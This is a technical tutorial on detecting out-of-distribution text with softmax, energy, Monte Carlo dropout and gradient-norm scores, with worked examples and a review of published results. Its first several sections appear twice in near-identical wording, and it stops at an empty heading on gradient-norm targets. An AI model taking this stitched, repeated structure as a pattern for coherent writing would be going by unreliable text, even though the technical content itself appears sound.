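# Monte Carlo dropout and gradient-norm scores for detecting out-of-distribution text

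## The detection task and the softmax scores to beat

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model is in-distribution (ID), meaning it comes from the same distribution as the training data, or comes from a different one. A text classifier needs this check because it divides a total probability of one among its known classes for any text it is given. Two families of scores can be computed using only the trained classifier. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures the uncertainty over the runs. Gradient-norm scores measure how strongly the input would change the network's weights if it were a training example. Both require more computation than scores taken directly from the classifier's output, so they need to detect OOD text better than those scores do.

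Suppose a publisher trains a classifier to sort stories into politics, sport and business, and someone pastes in a recipe for lentil soup. The classifier may well label it "politics" with a probability of 94%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute such confidence to the exponential function in the classifier's last step, which turns small differences between raw scores into large differences between probabilities. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted class had an average probability of 91%.

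### From text to probabilities

Most experiments on detecting OOD text use a fine-tuned encoder, a transformer network that reads the whole text at once and summarises it as a vector. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set the pattern. The model splits the text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special classification token in front. Each piece becomes a vector, and 12 transformer layers (in the base version) update all the vectors in the light of one another. The final vector at the classification token, 768 numbers long, is the feature vector $h$. A weight matrix $W$ with one row per class then produces the logits $z$, the raw class scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

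$$z = Wh, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This run from text to output is called a forward pass. Fine-tuning adjusts $W$ and all the encoder's weights together on labelled texts. Generative language models can also classify texts, but encoders are still used where speed matters. According to Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a specialised model takes 10 to 70 milliseconds to make a decision, while a large language model takes half a second to five seconds.

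### Three scores from one forward pass

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class, as a baseline. Predictive entropy uses the whole distribution and rises as the probability spreads over several classes. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), is computed from the logits instead of the probabilities.

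$$\text{MSP} = \max_k p_k, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

(Liu and colleagues include a temperature parameter in the energy; the formula above sets it to 1.)

Suppose the recipe gets logits of 4, 1 and 0 for politics, sport and business. Their exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 58.32, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.274, compared with 1.099 for an even split over three classes. The energy is −log 58.32, or −4.066. Now suppose a genuine story about a parliamentary vote gets logits of 8, 5 and 4. Each logit is higher by 4, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities and entropy are the same as for the recipe.

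| Score | Recipe (logits 4, 1, 0) | Vote story (logits 8, 5, 4) | Points to OOD when |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.936 | 0.936 | low |
| Predictive entropy | 0.274 | 0.274 | high |
| Energy | −4.066 | −8.066 | high |

MSP and entropy are the same for both texts, while the energy differs by exactly 4. I made these logits up to show the effect, but Liu and colleagues report a real case in which an image classifier gave an ID picture and an OOD picture top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, with energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

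## The detection task and the softmax scores to beat

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the distribution behind its training data (in-distribution, or ID) or from a different one. A text classifier needs this check because it divides a total probability of one among its known classes for any input. Two families of scores can be computed for this purpose using only the trained classifier. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures the uncertainty across the runs. Gradient-norm scores measure how strongly the input would change the network's weights if it were a training example. Both require more computation than reading the classifier's own output, so they need to outperform scores taken directly from that output.

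Suppose a publisher trains a classifier to sort stories into politics, sport and business, and someone pastes in a recipe. The classifier may well label it "politics" with a probability of 94%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute such confidence to the exponential function in the classifier's last step, which turns small changes in the raw class scores into large changes in the probabilities. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted class had an average probability of 91%.

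### From text to probabilities

Experiments on OOD text typically use a fine-tuned encoder, a transformer network that reads the whole text at once and summarises it as a vector. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set the pattern. Their model splits the text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special classification token in front. Each piece becomes a vector, and 12 transformer layers (in the base version) update all the vectors in the light of one another. The final vector at the classification token, 768 numbers long, is the feature vector $h$. A weight matrix $W$ with one row per class then produces the logits $z$, the raw class scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

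$$z = Wh, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This computation from text to output is called a forward pass. Fine-tuning adjusts $W$ and all the encoder's weights together on labelled texts. Generative language models can also classify texts, but encoders are still useful when speed matters. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts the time per decision at 10 to 70 milliseconds for a specialised model and half a second to five seconds for a large language model.

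### Three scores from one forward pass

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the probability of the predicted class. Predictive entropy uses the whole distribution and rises as the probability spreads over several classes. The energy score from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses the logits instead of the probabilities.

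$$\text{MSP} = \max_k p_k, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

(The full energy formula has a temperature parameter, here set to 1.)

Suppose the recipe produces the logits 4, 1 and 0 for politics, sport and business. Their exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00 and sum to 58.32, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.274, compared with 1.099 for an even split over three classes. The energy is −log 58.32, or −4.066. Now suppose a genuine story about a parliamentary vote produces the logits 8, 5 and 4. Each logit is 4 higher, but the softmax probabilities are the same because they depend only on the differences between logits.

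| Score | Recipe (logits 4, 1, 0) | Vote story (logits 8, 5, 4) | Points to OOD when |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.936 | 0.936 | low |
| Predictive entropy | 0.274 | 0.274 | high |
| Energy | −4.066 | −8.066 | high |

MSP and entropy are the same for both texts, while the energies differ by exactly 4. These logits are hypothetical, but Liu and colleagues show a real case from an image classifier, where an ID picture and an OOD picture had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

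Log MSP equals the largest logit plus the energy. For the recipe, 4 − 4.066 = −0.066, which is the logarithm of 0.936. This identity shows that MSP discards the overall level of the logits. It does not prove that energy outperforms softmax scores at spotting user requests outside a dialogue system's range, although *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) offers it as a proof of that. Whether the level carries any information about OOD inputs depends on the classifier. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of ID inputs, but adding a constant to all the logits leaves the usual training loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine the level. The advantage of energy therefore has to be measured on each task.

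Signs also differ between papers. Liu and colleagues use the negative energy, so that ID inputs score high. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) negates MSP so that every score rises with uncertainty.

### Measuring a detector

A detector flags an input when its uncertainty score passes a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates OOD from ID inputs without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input. If two OOD texts score 0.8 and 0.3 and three ID texts score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the OOD text has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

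Unlike AUROC, FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, the one at which the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted at that threshold, so lower is better. Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when OOD inputs are rare.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's early text results show that a misleading probability can still be a useful score. They trained a small network on six subjects of Reuters news and tested it on two held-out subjects. Stories on the held-out subjects got an average top probability of 72%, but ID stories tended to get higher ones, so MSP reached an AUROC of 92%. On held-out newsgroup topics, its AUROC was 75%. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that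 is "nontrivial to surpass".

### Ambiguous texts and unfamiliar ones

A classifier can be unsure for two reasons. The headline "Club's shares slide after relegation" fits sport and business about equally, and more training headlines would not settle it. This uncertainty lies in the text and its labels, and is called aleatoric. By contrast, the classifier has seen nothing like the soup recipe, and training on some labelled recipes would fix the problem. Uncertainty that comes from missing training data is called epistemic.

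An OOD score should measure epistemic uncertainty. If it also rises with aleatoric uncertainty, as it would for ambiguous headlines, it will flag ordinary ID texts, and a stricter threshold to spare them will let through OOD texts such as recipes. A single softmax output mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, since an even split between sport and business can come from either an ambiguous headline or an unfamiliar kind of text. MC dropout is appealing partly because disagreement between repeated predictions might isolate the epistemic part.

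Jelenić and colleagues have some indirect evidence that ambiguity makes OOD detection harder. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on several text collections and used sentences from a general corpus as OOD inputs. With patents as the ID data, MSP's AUROC rose from 70.2% to 89.7% when they kept only two of the patent classes. Keeping only two classes also raised it from 89.1% to 93.3% for Amazon reviews and from 75.0% to 78.1% for film genres. They suspect that fewer classes leave fewer ambiguous texts, so more of the remaining uncertainty comes from the OOD inputs. This is plausible, but a two-class task is also easier in other ways.

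### Kinds of shift

The difficulty of the task depends on how far the OOD texts are from the training data. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on the seven most frequent topics in a collection of HuffPost headlines, a setting close to the publisher's. Their near-OOD data were headlines from ten other topics and tweets on similar subjects, and their far-OOD data were reviews of films and businesses. MSP reached an AUROC of 74.2% on the other headlines and 74.8% on the tweets, but 84.2% to 96.6% on the reviews. Baran and colleagues used human judgement to separate near from far, and other papers set the boundary elsewhere.

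Out-of-distribution texts can also be divided by what has changed. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) separates the features of a text that depend on its class from those that do not. Semantic shift changes the class-dependent features, typically by bringing in classes absent from training, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Background shift changes the other features and leaves the classes alone. For example, book reviews given to a classifier of film reviews still contain "best" and "beautifully", but have "book" in place of "movie". The recipe shows both kinds of shift.

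The division matters because softmax scores should, in theory, miss background shift altogether. Write $s$ for the semantic features of a text $x$ and $b$ for the background features, and assume that the two are independent within each class. Then

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(s \mid y)\,p(b \mid y)\,p(y) \;\propto\; p(s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The middle factor drops out because the background is the same for every class $y$. A perfect classifier's probabilities, and any score computed from them, would therefore not depend on the background. Real classifiers don't follow this exactly. Arora and colleagues found that a larger RoBERTa model separated film reviews from business reviews much better than the base model did, and they guess that the larger model had learned some background features.

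Their base model still shows the predicted pattern. With five news topics as ID data and the remaining topics as OOD data, MSP reached an AUROC of 78.9%. With SST-2 film-review sentences as ID data and Yelp reviews as OOD data, a background shift, it reached 57.5%. The classifier also labeled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than on the SST-2 test set, so accepting them as ID would have done little harm.

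Published softmax baselines for SST-2 against Yelp differ by about twenty points. Using MSP with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, Arora and colleagues report 57.5%, Jelenić and colleagues 54.3%, and Baran and colleagues 75.7%. Training may account for some of the gap, since Arora and colleagues stopped after three passes over the data, whereas Baran and colleagues allowed up to a hundred and stopped when validation results no longer improved. With baselines this far apart, a gain of one or two points over softmax means little unless both figures come from the same experiment.

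### Dropout and gradients in training

MC dropout and gradient norms both use operations that normally run only during training. Dropout is a way to reduce overfitting. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) left out each hidden unit with probability 0.5 for each presentation of a training example, so that no unit could rely on another being present. At test time they used all the units and halved their outgoing weights, because twice as many were now active. A common variant, used in the speech recognition paper *Improvements to deep convolutional neural networks for LVCSR* (2013), instead multiplies the remaining signals by $1/(1-p)$ during training, where $p$ is the dropout rate, and turns dropout off at test time.

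There are two reasons to turn dropout off at test time. First, a network with $n$ units contains $2^n$ thinned networks, far too many to average one by one, and *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes the full network with rescaled weights as a simple approximation to that average. Second, the full network gives the same answer every time, whereas with dropout on, the answer changes from run to run, a variation that MC dropout uses.

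During training, a loss measures the classifier's error on a labelled text. The loss is usually $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed a little. Training then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The backward pass computes all these slopes in one sweep, from the loss back towards the input. It starts at the logits, where the slope is the probability minus 1 for the correct class and simply the probability for every other class. With the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 and "politics" as the correct label, the slopes are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017, so the weights need little change. With "sport" as the correct label, they are 0.936, −0.953 and 0.017, so the weights need to change much more. Multiplying these slopes by the entries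 of $h$ gives the gradient for $W$. The chain rule then extends the calculation through $W$ to the feature vector and back through the encoder, layer by layer, using values stored during the forward pass. Ordinary prediction stops after the forward pass. A deployed classifier also has no correct label, so a gradient-norm score has to use a substitute.

### What each score needs

Jelenić and colleagues sort detection methods by the access they require. Black-box methods need only the model's outputs, and MSP and entropy clearly qualify. Jelenić and colleagues also count energy as black-box, but that holds only if the outputs include the logits. The recipe and the vote story had identical probabilities, so nobody could recover their energies from the probabilities alone. White-box methods need the weights and the architecture. MC dropout is white-box because dropout must be switched back on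 inside the model, and gradient norms are white-box because the backward pass runs through the network's layers.

Open-box methods need training or validation data, or control over the training. Examples are an ensemble of separately trained classifiers and the distance from a text's feature vector to those of the training texts. In practice, even the black-box scores need some ID texts, because Liu and colleagues, like most users of FPR95, set the threshold from the scores of ID data. If a hosted classifier returns only class probabilities, its users are limited to MSP and entropy.

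## Computing a Monte Carlo dropout score

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) named MC dropout in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* and argued on theoretical grounds that the variation between its passes can be used as a measure of the model's uncertainty. "Monte Carlo" is a general term for estimating a quantity by random sampling.

### From repeated passes to one number

The procedure has four steps:

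1. Put the trained classifier in prediction mode, but leave its dropout layers on, at the rate used in training.
2. Run the same text through it $T$ times. On each pass, draw a fresh random mask (the list of units to leave out) for every dropout layer. Pass $t$ gives the class probabilities $p^{(t)}$.
3. Average the probabilities over the passes: $\bar p_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_k^{(t)}$.
4. Reduce the results to a single number.

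Step 1 is easy to get wrong, because the usual command for prediction mode also turns dropout off. The $T$ outputs are then identical.

There are several ways to do step 4. Writing $H$ for entropy and $c$ for the class with the highest average probability, four common summaries are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{MSP of the mean} &= \max_k \bar p_k \\
\text{Entropy of the mean} &= H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k \\
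\text{Mutual information} &= H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\!\left(p^{(t)}\right) \\
\text{Variance of the predicted class} &= \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_c^{(t)} - \bar p_c\right)^2
\end{aligned}
$$

A low MSP suggests an OOD input, as does high entropy, mutual information or variance. MSP and entropy use only the averaged probabilities, whereas mutual information and variance also depend on how much the passes differ. Mutual information measures how much knowing the mask would reveal, on average, about the predicted class. It is never negative, because the entropy of the averaged distribution is at least the average of the individual passes' entropies. It is zero only when every pass gives the same probabilities.

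Suppose the publisher's classifier has two classes, sport and business. The ambiguous headline "Club's shares slide after relegation" gets the probabilities (0.5, 0.5) on every pass. The recipe gets (0.95, 0.05) on half the passes and (0.05, 0.95) on the other half. Both average to (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.6931. Each pass on the headline also has an entropy of 0.6931, so its mutual information is 0. Each pass on the recipe has an entropy of 0.1985, so its mutual information is 0.6931 − 0.1985, or about 0.495.

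| Input | Probabilities on each pass | MSP of the mean | Entropy of the mean | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ambiguous headline | always (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| B: recipe | (0.95, 0.05) or (0.05, 0.95) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.495 | 0.203 |
| C: another recipe | always (0.95, 0.05) | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0 | 0 |

Inputs A and B show why mutual information is attractive. A is an ambiguous but familiar headline, B is an unfamiliar recipe, and only mutual information and variance distinguish them. None of the four summaries would flag input C, an OOD text that the classifier confidently labels "sport" whichever units are dropped. Its mutual information is the same as the headline's, because mutual information measures how much the passes disagree, regardless of how confident their shared answer is.

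### The argument that dropout is approximately Bayesian

Why should disagreement between random masks have anything to do with missing training data? Gal and Ghahramani's answer starts from Bayesian statistics. Ordinary training produces a single setting $\omega$ of the weights. A Bayesian model considers all possible settings and gives each one a probability based on the training data $D$ and on a prior, a distribution that describes which settings were plausible beforehand. The resulting distribution over settings is the posterior, and a prediction averages over it:

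$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

Parameter settings that fit the training data will mostly agree in their predictions where that data is plentiful. They may disagree on unfamiliar text, because the training data did not constrain their predictions there. Disagreement between settings drawn from the posterior therefore measures epistemic uncertainty.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference gets round the problem by choosing a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and adjusting it to be as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Gal and Ghahramani build their $q$ by taking each weight matrix $M$ and setting random columns to zero:

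$$\omega = M \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } r \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-r \end{cases}$$

Setting a column to zero has the same effect as dropping the unit that feeds into it, so $r$ is the dropout rate and each sample from $q$ is the network with one random dropout mask. To fit $q$ to the posterior, one minimises

$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

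where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels and $p(\omega)$ is the prior. The integral is the training loss averaged over masks, which dropout training already estimates by drawing a random mask for each example. The KL term keeps $q$ close to the prior. Gal and Ghahramani show that it is approximately a penalty on the squares of the weights, and most training recipes already include such a penalty under the name of weight decay.

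On this view, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has been fitting $q$ all along. Running the network with dropout on draws samples from $q$, and $\bar p$ estimates the Bayesian prediction. The classifier needs no retraining, which explains much of the method's popularity. (The full derivation identifies the Bayesian model as a deep Gaussian process, which places a probability distribution over functions.)

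Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii and tested them on dates far beyond the training period. An ordinary dropout network predicted a value that made no sense, with high confidence. MC dropout also got the value wrong, but its predictions varied more between passes than they did near the training data, as intended. This spread kept increasing with distance from the data in networks with ReLU units, a common type, but levelled off in networks with tanh units.

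They also gradually rotated an image of a handwritten 1 and ran 100 passes of a digit classifier on each of twelve versions. The predicted digit changed from 1 to 5 to 7. For images in the middle of the rotation, the ranges of the raw scores for different digits overlapped, and the softmax probability of the predicted digit varied greatly between passes. These examples are encouraging, but they use only a handful of inputs, and neither measures how well the spread separates OOD from ID inputs.

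### More data need not reduce the spread

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) show in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that dropout with a fixed rate lacks this property. If every training example is repeated a thousand times, the average training loss is unchanged, so training has the same best solution and the dropout passes have the same spread.

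One might object that this proof keeps weight decay fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation makes it weaker as the training set grows. Osband and colleagues have a second example that deals with this. A very simple network estimates the average of some quantity by adding up the outputs of $d$ units, each dropped at rate $r$. After training, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its predictions satisfy

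$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} = \sqrt{\frac{r}{d(1-r)}}$$

This formula does not include the amount of data or the weight decay. With 100 units and a dropout rate of 0.1, the standard deviation is 3.3% of the mean, whether the training set has ten observations or ten million. At a rate of 0.5, it is 10%. Osband and colleagues saw the same problem in a small network with two hidden layers, where the dropout spread did not narrow with more data. The spread across several networks trained on resampled data was much more reasonable.

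The main reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Gal analyses linear regression exactly and shows that when the rate is fitted together with the weights, the best rate falls to zero as the data grow without limit. The approximate posterior then shrinks to a single point, as it should. One term in the fitting objective favours a rate of 0.5, and its weight is proportional to the size of the layer divided by the number of training examples. The fitted rate therefore tends to be higher for larger layers and lower for larger training sets.

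For deep networks, Gal proposes adjusting the dropout rate by gradient descent during training. An on-or-off mask has no useful gradient with respect to the rate, so he replaces it with values between 0 and 1 that are mostly close to 0 or 1. The chapter's results are mixed. In one experiment, a rate of 0.5 scored better than no dropout on the fitting objective but gave worse predictions on test data. Osband and colleagues accept that a learned rate improves the approximation, but note that nothing guarantees how quickly it does so.

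If the spread were too large by the same factor for every text, OOD detection would not be affected, because the ranking of texts and the AUROC would stay the same. A classifier's probabilities can also become more stable across dropout passes even when its logits do not. Suppose the gap between two classes' logits is 2, with a standard deviation of 10% of the gap. One standard deviation either way moves the predicted class's probability between 0.858 and 0.900. If more training widens the gap to 8 and the standard deviation is still 10% of it, the probability moves only between 0.9993 and 0.9998. The probability varies less only because the gap is wider, and MSP already responds to a wider gap. To the extent that dropout spread works like this in real text classifiers, it will add little to MSP.

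### How poor is the approximation?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of $q$. A mask can only keep a weight or set it to zero, so a network with $P$ droppable weights has at most $2^P$ possible settings. $q$ puts all of its probability on these settings, which almost certainly don't include the true one.

They demonstrate this with a regression model that has ten weights and whose exact posterior is known. Dropout gives 1,024 possible functions, none of which is the true one. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout approximation is infinite. A Gaussian approximation that treats the weights as independent has a divergence of 3.19, and the best one that models correlations between them has a divergence of 0.84.

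The infinite value is less serious than it sounds, because any finite collection of networks would get the same result, including an ensemble of separately trained classifiers. The test therefore doesn't separate useful collections from useless ones. Le Folgoc and colleagues make the stronger point that training chooses only one set of weights, and the 1,024 functions all come from putting zeros in different places in that set. The approximation therefore has many separate peaks even if the true posterior has only one, and the positions of those peaks don't indicate which other weights would fit the data.

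Gal gives a partial answer in a thesis chapter. He considers a prior under which whole rows of weights are exactly zero with some probability, and derives an approximate posterior that looks much like dropout, except that the probability of dropping a row depends on the data. Le Folgoc and colleagues also suggest reading dropout as a model with a prior that favours zeros, and they criticise drawing the masks from this prior instead of fitting them. Both accounts point to the same gap in the ordinary method, which drops every unit in a layer at the same preset rate.

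These tests give good reason not to treat mutual information from MC dropout as a direct measure of epistemic uncertainty, but none of them measured OOD detection. A poor approximation to the posterior could still give OOD texts higher scores than ID texts, and only experiments with real classifiers can show whether it does.

### Which layers and what rate

The theory requires dropout before every layer of weights, but many networks have it in fewer places. Gal and Ghahramani's own digit classifier had it only before the last layer. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain that restricting dropout to the later layers amounts to treating those layers as Bayesian and using a single fixed estimate of the weights in the earlier ones. Devlin and colleagues, however, trained BERT with a dropout rate of 0.1 on all layers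 and kept that rate for fine-tuning.

Suppose dropout acts only on the feature vector $h$, just before the weight matrix $W$ produces the logits. The encoder's output is then the same on every pass, and the variance of each logit has an exact formula (assuming the usual rescaling of the units that remain):

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_k) = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_j \left(W_{kj}h_j\right)^2$$

The score now depends entirely on $h$. If the encoder gives a recipe nearly the same feature vector as a sports story, running more passes won't separate their scores. Leaving dropout on inside the encoder lets $h$ vary between passes, which can show whether the encoder's features for a text are sensitive to dropout. However, this requires running the whole encoder on every pass.

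The formula also shows that the spread depends on the dropout rate through the factor $r/(1-r)$, which is 0.11 at a rate of 0.1 and 1 at a rate of 0.5. If $W$ and $h$ stay the same, the standard deviation of the logits is therefore three times as large at the higher rate. Retraining the classifier at that rate changes $W$ and $h$, since the classifier can adapt. Gal and Ghahramani found that tanh networks trained with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had different amounts of uncertainty early in training but almost the same amount by the end.

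Dropout rates vary a lot in practice. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.5 for the digit classifier, 0.1 or 0.2 for the carbon dioxide networks, and 0.05 or 0.005 for networks with only 50 hidden units. In his thesis chapter, Gal advises higher rates for larger models and suggests choosing the rate by its effect on the likelihood of held-out data. For an existing classifier, the rate used in training is a sensible starting point. A higher rate may produce more disagreement, but it also drops more units than the classifier was trained with, so disagreement can rise on ID texts as well. Models trained without dropout have this problem at every rate.

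### How many passes

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots, but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the mean and uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues used 32 in experiments that included a text task. The sampling error of an average falls with the square root of the number of passes, so halving the error takes four times as many passes. If the probability of the predicted class has a standard deviation of 0.2 between passes, its average has a standard error of 0.063 after 10 passes, 0.037 after 30 and 0.020 after 100.

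Estimates of mutual information are also biased downward when there are few passes. Suppose each pass on the recipe gives (0.95, 0.05) or (0.05, 0.95) at random, rather than the passes splitting evenly. Two passes then agree half the time, which makes the estimate zero. The expected estimate is 0.247 with two passes, 0.452 with ten and 0.481 with thirty, while the true value is 0.495. The headline's estimate is always zero, so the bias shrinks the difference between the two texts.

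A threshold chosen with 30 passes should not be used with 10. Texts near the threshold may be accepted on one run and flagged on the next. Fixing the random seed makes the decision repeatable but doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

### Separating the effect of entropy from the effect of dropout

The choice of summary statistic can matter as much as the repeated passes, but papers often report a result for "MC dropout" as if it were a single score. If a paper compares the entropy of averaged passes with the MSP of an ordinary pass, both the statistic and the use of repeated passes differ, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

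Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, separated them for images. They collected 525 pretrained classifiers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They took OOD images from classes in a larger version of ImageNet, leaving out classes that overlapped with the known ones, such as "bear" when "brown bear" was a known class. For each classifier, they ranked the remaining classes by its average confidence on their images and built eleven test sets, from the easiest OOD classes to the hardest.

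Their MC dropout score was the entropy of the mean over 30 passes. It generally detected OOD images better than MSP from one ordinary pass, with the largest gains on the easier test sets. Entropy from one ordinary pass, without dropout, also improved on MSP in most cases, although not for the typical classifier at three of the harder levels. MC dropout was only slightly better than this single-pass entropy at most levels, but for a few classifiers it was much better or much worse.

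Part of the apparent benefit of MC dropout can therefore come from replacing MSP with entropy, which requires no extra passes. Galil and colleagues present the comparisons as box plots, so the average share is hard to quantify. They also rebuilt the test sets for each score, using the classes that were hardest for that score. This avoids favouring scores that weren't used to choose the classes, but it means the scores are not compared on identical images.

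The same split need not apply to text, because it depends on the number of classes. With two classes, entropy rises as MSP falls, so the two scores rank texts in the same order. Any gain for MC dropout with entropy on a two-class sentiment task must therefore come from the repeated passes or from chance. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.673 and 0.950. Replacing MSP with entropy could therefore change the results for a dialogue system that recognises dozens of kinds of request, so a fair test of MC dropout on such a system needs single-pass entropy as a baseline.

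The variation ratio, which Gal and Ghahramani mention, is another measure of disagreement. It is the share of passes whose predicted class differs from the most common one. It is easy to explain but coarse. With ten passes and two classes, it can take only six values, from 0 to 0.5, so many texts will get the same score.

### Measuring the spread inside the network

The summaries so far use only the final probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues also use embeddings, the vectors that each layer produces. For each layer, they record the text's embedding on every pass, compute the cosine distance between every pair of embeddings (496 pairs for 32 passes) and keep the largest. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This gives one number per layer.

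They chose angles because ordinary straight-line distance turned out to be misleading. In a test with a digit classifier, images of letters were the OOD inputs, and their last-layer embeddings had a smaller straight-line spread than those of genuine digits. The squared distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$ is

$$\|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\|u\|\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

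and so it depends on how long the vectors are. Suppose an ID input has embeddings of length 10 that are 10 degrees apart, while an OOD input has embeddings of length 2 that are 40 degrees apart. The straight-line distances are 1.74 and 1.37, which makes the OOD input look more stable. The cosine distances are 0.015 and 0.234, which put the two in the right order. Osband and colleagues' simple network has a similar problem, since its spread is a fixed fraction of the size of its prediction. When Nguyen and colleagues switched to cosine distance, the letters had the larger spread, as one would hope.

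Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the angles capture differences that mutual information misses. Adding the same constant to every logit can completely change the direction of the logit vector without affecting the softmax probabilities. If two passes differ only by such a constant, their mutual information is zero even if their logit vectors point in different directions.

For their language test, they trained a network that reads text character by character to distinguish French, Spanish, German, English, Italian and Portuguese. The OOD inputs were texts in Basque, Polish, Luganda, Finnish, Tongan and Xhosa. They trained a second, small classifier (a logistic regression or a random forest) to separate ID from OOD texts, instead of using the embedding spread as a score by itself. They trained this classifier on 10 to 100 labelled texts of each kind, with all the OOD texts in one language,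 and tested it on the other OOD languages.

One version of this detector used the MSP, entropy and mutual information from the dropout passes, and another used these plus the spread in each layer. Adding the spread raised the AUROC by 6 points on average and by 15 at most. For example, with 100 labelled texts of each kind and Basque as the training language, the logistic regression's AUROC rose from 88.8% to 92.6%. With only ten texts of each kind, the AUROC still rose from 87.8% to 92.6%.

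The 15-point gain overstates the benefit. A random forest trained on 100 Tongan texts improved from 76.5% to 91.5% AUROC, but a logistic regression with the same three basic features and amount of data already reached 85.7%. The gain over the better basic detector was therefore about 6 points, in line with the average.

The publisher's situation also differs from the one tested here. The method requires labelled OOD texts, which makes it open-box in Jelenić and colleagues' terms, and an unfamiliar language is a more obvious change than an unfamiliar news topic. Both detectors used MC dropout, so the 6 points measure what the embeddings add to the usual dropout summaries, not how much either detector would improve on MSP from a single ordinary pass.

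## Computing a gradient-norm score

Without a correct label, a gradient-norm score needs another target for the loss, usually the predicted class or a uniform distribution over all the classes. A larger norm tends to indicate out-of-distribution text when the target is the predicted class, but in-distribution text when the target is uniform.

### Two substitutes for the correct label

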